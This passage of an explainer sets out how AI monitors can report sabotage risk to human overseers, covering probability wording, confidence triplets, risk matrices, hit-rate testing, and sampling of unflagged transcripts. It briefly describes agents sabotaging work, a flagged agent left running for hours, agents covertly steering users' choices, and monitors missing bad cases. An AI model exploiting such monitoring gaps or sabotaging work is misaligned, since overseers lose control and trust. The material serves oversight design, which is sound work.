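When analysts largely agreed, officials were much less willing to wait if they would learn little by waiting, but when analysts disagreed, officials wanted to wait almost regardless of how much they would learn. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but if someone overseeing a running agent did the same, the delay could be harmful. A report that shows disagreement between monitors should also state whether any available check could resolve it.

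In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated the three parts of confidence separately. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed consistently from question to question. Even untrained people can therefore tell the parts apart, which weakens the case for merging them to simplify a report.

### Stating how far an estimate could move

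Lewis calls an estimate "resilient" if more information or thought would not change it much. A person may give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads, and a 50% chance that it is now morning in a town they have never heard of. A few seconds of searching online would move the second estimate almost to 0% or 100% but would not change the first. Calling both "roughly 50%" would hide this difference. Lewis would state how far each estimate might move after another five hours' work, or how far it might be from a better forecaster's.

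This works well for the two agents. The report "30%, and the log file could move it to 5% or 80%" contains everything the overseer needs for the calculation. "Somewhere between 5% and 80%" omits the 30% estimate, and "possible sabotage" omits all three numbers and the log file.

Reporting how resilient an estimate is to new information makes a report longer. Resilience also depends on what the new information is, since an estimate may stay the same after an hour's thought but change sharply when someone opens a file. A monitor's report should therefore name the check that would supply the information. The possible results it lists for that check are also estimates, but a developer can test them by giving the monitor the missing file in past cases and recording its new probability.

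### The case for imprecise methods

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool when ignorance matters more than randomness. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can give three reasonable answers about the next roll:

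- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because one side certainly has one.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after removing the evidence against, is 4/6, because only two sides certainly don't.
- **Probability** is about 1/3, if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

Lohn records such a state of knowledge as a "confidence triplet" of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that something will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

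Triplets can distinguish between experts who give the same probability. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 25%. That figure could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], a firm view that extinction is improbable, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which represents almost total ignorance. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

For the overseer's two agents, the triplets might be [0.3, 0.7, 0] and [0.03, 0.07, 0.9]. These show that the monitor knows much less about the second agent, but the overseer still has to choose a probability to act on. With the earlier cut points of 0.25% and 39%, using the second agent's belief of 3% would lead to a review, while using its plausibility of 93% would lead to a halt. Lohn's formula turns the triplet back into 30%, which would lead to a review, but sharing the ignorance equally between guilt and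 innocence would give 48%, which would lead to a halt. The overseer also can't tell from a 0.9 for ignorance whether one log file would remove it or nothing would.

Combining triplets is even harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. He shows that the combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on how the method handles conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

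| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume independent evidence. Lohn's alternative, logarithmic pooling, is more suitable for two monitors that read the same transcript because it works much like an average. Lohn acknowledges that the existence of several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and says the main aim is clearer thinking and communication rather than greater accuracy.

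Lohn's argument is strongest for events with no track record. Most monitors have a track record or can build one, and a base rate and labelled cases give good reasons to prefer some probabilities to others. Lewis's method helps little in a new kind of work where nobody can list the useful checks. In that case, it is better to admit ignorance openly than to invent a range.

Lohn's practical advice is to ask for the probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for the claim and how strong it is against it. This is also good advice for monitors, and it doesn't require the arithmetic. A monitor might give 2% because it found written permission or because it found nothing, and the probability alone doesn't show which.

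### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid of probability and severity in which each cell has a level such as "low", "medium" or "high". *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends that AI companies use risk matrices, because they are easy to use and allow comparisons between different kinds of risk. It also warns that the ratings depend on how finely people divide the risks. Splitting one risk into ten gives each part a lower probability and severity, so all ten may look minor.

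Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the cells can also rank risks in the wrong order. Take a grid on which both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. Two low ratings make a low risk, two high ratings make a high risk, and one of each makes a medium risk. Suppose that worse problems are rarer, so that

frequency = 0.75 − severity.

In a risk matrix, a problem with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 can count as medium, although its expected harm is only 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A problem with a severity and frequency of 0.375 counts as low, although its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as much. Among problems whose severity and frequency add up to 0.75, as in both examples, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare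 only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tried this on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of expected harm, but the matrix put no real infection in a higher category than a more harmful one. Such misrankings occurred only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the overall pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

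A monitor's cases probably meet Cox's condition too, since agents misname files far more often than they steal databases. Better design helps only somewhat. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version whose cells grow with the risk. Members of the public who used it answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. A matrix may still be useful in a meeting where nobody has numbers. But when a monitor has already computed a probability, software can multiply it by the expected loss, and a grid only makes the result coarser.

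### Three fields

The smallest report that keeps the quantities apart has one field for each. For the agent that deleted files while the monitor couldn't open the ticket, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probability of a named problem | 12% that the deletion was sabotage |
| Average loss if the problem is real | 500 times the cost of a review |
| Most useful remaining check, and where it could move the probability | Read the ticket: 0.2% if it authorised the deletion, 47% if it didn't |

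Software can recommend a response based on these entries and the downsides of responding. The loss has to be an average over the ways the problem could turn out, because a deletion might destroy a spare copy or the only one. When the monitor knows of no useful check, the last field should read "none known", which doesn't imply that the evidence is good.

Overseers sometimes have to defend a decision, such as suspending an engineer's account, to other people. They then need the evidence itself, and a link to the relevant transcript lines would help them more than the words "moderate confidence".

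## Testing whether the judgment survives the report

A developer can test a report by showing it to overseers in cases where the developer already knows the outcome. The test has to identify the step at which an accurate probability leads to a bad decision, and sometimes a single word in the report can cause the mistake.

### A 30% chance reported as "unlikely"

Suppose sabotage would cause a loss of 100 and halting an agent would cause a loss of 25. An overseer should halt the agent whenever the probability of sabotage is above 25%. A monitor gives an action a calibrated 30% probability of being sabotage. Software converts this to "unlikely", the term for 20% to 45% in ODNI's list. The overseer takes "unlikely" to mean about 20%, as the average reader does, and lets the agent continue. The expected loss is 30, compared with 25 for halting.

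The monitor's estimate was sound, the software applied the list correctly, and the overseer used the right threshold. The word alone reversed the decision.

| What the report prints | Probability the overseer acts on | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | About 20% | Continue | 30 |
| "unlikely (20–45%)", read as its middle | 32.5% | Halt | 25 |
| "unlikely (20–45%)", read as its lower end | 20% | Continue | 30 |
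| "30%: halt" | 30% | Halt | 25 |

The bracketed range helps only some overseers because the threshold falls inside it. Mandel and Irwin point out that if the developer drops the word, a range can instead show the margin of error for the particular case. A range of 27–33% would be entirely above the threshold.

Naming the action avoids the problem, but the developer can't just rename the "unlikely" band "halt". At 22%, letting the agent continue is the better choice, so the cut point has to move from 20% to 25%. Overseers may also follow a wrong recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. A test should include some wrong recommendations and count how many the overseers reject.

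### Scoring four versions of the judgment

To find where accuracy is lost across many cases, the developer takes labelled cases that played no part in the recalibration and calculates the Brier score for four versions of each judgment:

1. the monitor's raw score, read as a probability (7 out of 10 becomes 70%)
2. the recalibrated probability
3. the average recalibrated probability in the case's category
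4. the probability that overseers say they understood

For the last of these, overseers see the report in its usual layout and answer a question such as "Out of 100 cases reported like this, how many would be sabotage?"

Suppose the test uses 1,000 actions, and the share that were sabotage in each row matches the recalibrated probability.

| Actions | Raw score | Recalibrated | Label | Category mean | Overseers' reading |
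|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 30% | 10% | very unlikely | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | unlikely | 35% | 20% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | unlikely | 35% | 20% |
| 100 | 90% | 70% | likely | 70% | 70% |

The next table gives each version's Brier score and the cost of acting on that version, using the same costs as before.

| Version | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1690 | 25,000 |
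| Recalibrated probability | 0.1290 | 14,500 |
| Category mean | 0.1295 | 14,500 |
| Overseers' reading | 0.1340 | 16,500 |

Recalibration lowers the Brier score by 0.04. Sorting into categories then raises it by 0.0005. The overseers' misreading of "unlikely" raises it by another 0.0045, nine times as much, so this developer should change the label before adding more categories.

With 1,000 cases, the difference due to sorting has a standard error of about 0.0007, so a real test could not detect it. The difference due to misreading has a standard error of about 0.002 and would be barely detectable.

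The developer should score each overseer's answer separately and then average the scores, because averaging the answers first would hide the effect of disagreement between overseers. If half the overseers take "unlikely" to mean 10% and half take it to mean 30%, their average reading is 20%, but their average Brier score on every "unlikely" case is 0.01 higher than if they had all read it as 20%.

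It also matters whether the overseers' answers still distinguish the cases. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, calculate how well a perfectly rational person could do knowing only what participants answered. Here, such a person would learn to read an answer of 20% as 35%, and would then lose nothing. The developer can fix this error by telling overseers what the label means. If overseers gave the same answer for "unlikely" and "likely", that would not help, and the developer would need different labels.

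### What the errors cost

Reading 30% as 20% adds only 0.01 to the Brier score but reverses the decision, while reading 70% as 90% adds 0.04 and leaves the decision unchanged. The developer should therefore also compare the losses from the overseers' actions with the losses from acting on the recalibrated probability.

Wu and colleagues also recommend calculating what someone could achieve without seeing the report. In the example, 21% of the actions are sabotage. Someone who knew only that rate would let every agent continue, for a loss of 21,000. Acting on the recalibrated probabilities lowers the loss to 14,500, a reduction of 6,500. Acting on the overseers' readings lowers it to 16,500, a reduction of 4,500, which is 69% of the reduction the probabilities achieve.

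The overseers' actions may have a higher expected cost than their readings imply. Suppose they correctly read "likely" as 70% but still let 20 of those 100 agents continue. Each of those 20 decisions has an expected cost of 70 instead of 25, which raises the total to 17,400. Misreading accounts for 2,000 of the 2,900 lost, and the choice of action accounts for the other 900. The developer can't separate the two without asking the overseers for their probabilities, because little can be inferred about an overseer's beliefs from a choice between halting and continuing.

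*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) lists four places where a decision maker can fall short: their initial beliefs, how they read the information, how they revise their beliefs, and how they choose an action. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four. Overseers who let cases labeled "likely" continue may not know how much harm sabotage does, in which case better labels won't help.

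Participants also need a reason to read the report. Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which people use a weather forecast to decide whether to salt a car park. On average, someone who ignored the forecast would earn 92.0 cents per decision, and someone who used it perfectly would earn 94.3 cents. With only 2.3 cents at stake, poor results might only show that participants hadn't bothered to read the forecast.

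Delay is another problem. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that records only the final decision would count this as a success.

Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. Airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. The developer knows the correct answer in these cases, but the results probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

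### Checking each category's hit rate

Once the report is in use, the developer can check each category's hit rate, the share of its cases that turn out to be true. The developer should compare the hit rate with the category's average recalibrated probability, because the two can differ widely even when both fall inside the official band. For example, if the "likely" band runs from 55% to 80%, and its cases average 78% but only 57% prove true, the monitor is overconfident.

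Small samples can't settle the question. If 14 of 20 cases marked "likely" are true, the hit rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. That covers the whole of ODNI's band for "likely" and extends beyond it at both ends. A common shortcut for calculating the interval is to add two successes and two failures. This gives 16 out of 24, or 67%, and

67% ± 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 24)

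which is 67% plus or minus 19 points, almost the same interval.

To estimate a hit rate of about p to within w either way, the developer needs roughly

p × (1 − p) × (1.96/w)²

cases. For a hit rate near 70%, that is 81 cases for a margin of 10 points and 323 for a margin of 5. A category where about 3% of cases are bad needs a much smaller margin to be informative, and a margin of 1 point takes about 1,100 cases.

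Checking many categories will also produce false alarms. Even if seven categories are all well calibrated, there is about a 30% chance that at least one 95% interval will miss the true rate.

The human labels can be wrong too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had a person check three AI judges on ten runs each. One judge agreed with the person on only seven, but the researchers concluded that the person had misread the scoring guide. For another judge, the person couldn't tell in two cases whether the behaviour had occurred. The researchers left those two out instead of counting them as negatives, which would have treated missing evidence as evidence that the behaviour hadn't occurred.

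### The cases nobody reviewed

Reviewers mostly read cases that the monitor has flagged, so their records contain little about what it missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, explain that it arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis only for selected patients, and that it distorts estimates of both sensitivity (the share of true cases a test catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases it clears).

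Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers read only those 100 and find that 60 are bad. Because every transcript they read was flagged, the monitor seems to have caught every bad transcript and to have zero specificity, meaning that it flagged every harmless one too.

Reviewers can correct for this by also reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, drawn at a known rate, and weighting each one by the inverse of that rate. Suppose they read one in 20 of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts, or 495, and find two bad ones. Each stands for 20 transcripts, so the monitor missed about 40.

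| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |

The monitor's sensitivity is therefore about 60% (60/100). Without the weights, it would have seemed to be 97% (60/62). The monitor's specificity is 99.6% (9,860/9,900).

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two bad transcripts. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 5 to 145, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 29% to 93%. The estimate is still much more useful than an apparent sensitivity of 100%.

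A monitor can have high precision, meaning that most of the cases it flags are truly bad, and still miss many bad cases. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job adverts by whether they offered remote work. About 95% of the adverts it labelled as remote really were, but it missed at least half of the remote jobs, including 50% of those in the lowest fifth by pay and 59% of those in the highest. A monitor might likewise miss more of one kind of sabotage than another, so reviewers should record what kinds of cases they find in the unflagged sample.

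The weights work only if reviewers choose cases at random. If they pick unflagged transcripts that look odd, those transcripts will contain more sabotage than the rest, and weighting them will exaggerate the total. Medicine has a similar correction by Begg and Greenes, which *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies to breast cancer diagnosis. The correction uses verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients with similar test results are ill. It assumes that, among patients with similar results, doctors' choice of whom to verify is unrelated to who is ill.

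The agents must not be able to predict the sample either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes sending every flagged answer to a judge and sending each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and it is hidden from both AI systems.

Reviewers can find more bad cases for the same effort by sampling suspicious transcripts more heavily. If they read one in 3 of the transcripts just below the flagging threshold and one in 50 of the rest, each bad transcript they find counts as 3 in the first group and 50 in the second. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day. Sampling by risk score as well as by number of views multiplied the share of violations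 in its samples by 6 to 11, and weighting the results kept the estimates unbiased.

Sampling high scores too heavily makes the estimate less precise, because one bad case from a rarely sampled group can then swing it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the sampling probability proportional to the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the cases into groups first and favouring high scores only within each group, which guards against badly calibrated scores.

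### Correcting an overall rate

Some reports cover a whole body of work instead of a single case, for example that an AI judge found 60% of an agent's answers correct. This rate can be wrong even if the judge examined every answer, because the judge rarely accepts exactly as many wrong answers as it rejects correct ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It accepts 90% of correct answers, but also 30% of incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, it will accept

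0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

of them. This judge's reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%, and too low whenever the true rate is above it.

| True share correct | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

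For a reported rate of 60%, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

The developer has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from labelled cases, which adds uncertainty. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers labelled, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers. Having people label 200 randomly chosen answers and counting the correct ones would give a margin of only 7 points. The correction is more precise than a direct count only when the judge is accurate enough. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, met their condition.

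The correction is more useful when the labelled cases come from earlier work with a different share of correct answers. Sensitivity describes how the judge treats correct answers and specificity describes how it treats incorrect ones, so a change in that share does not by itself affect either. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections become biased when the share changes.

When problems are rare, false positives can also distort the overall rate. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of items break a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so the reported rate is nearly double the true one. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate.

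However, a false-positive rate this low is hard to measure. A thousand harmless transcripts would produce one false alarm on average, but could easily produce none or three. Three would give an estimated false-positive rate of 0.3%. With a reported rate of 0.2%, the corrected rate would then be negative, so the developer would need more labels before reporting any rate.

### When to test again

The whole test should be repeated for each new monitor, because its scores may not mean the same thing as the previous monitor's. Dobi and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by more than 10 points between individual models, and they insist on checking against expert labels at every model update.

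Developers should also retest when the monitored model changes, even if the monitor or judge stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

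A new base rate changes what every score means. If the odds of sabotage halve, a score that used to mean a 30% chance of sabotage now means about 18%, which is below the 25% threshold for halting. Under the assumptions given earlier, the developer can correct for this with Bayes' rule, without new labels, and then recalculate the category means and hit rates. An apparent change in the base rate may also be caused by the judge. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, its staff relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before they accept the change as real.

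New overseers may read the labels differently, but the developer can test this by reusing the old cases and repeating only the parts of the test that involve people. This partial test is also worth running after a serious incident, even if the overseers haven't changed. Wintle and colleagues note that people's interpretation of ambiguous information about uncertainty is especially sensitive to how memorable a hazard's consequences are, so "unlikely" may mean something different to overseers who have just dealt with sabotage.
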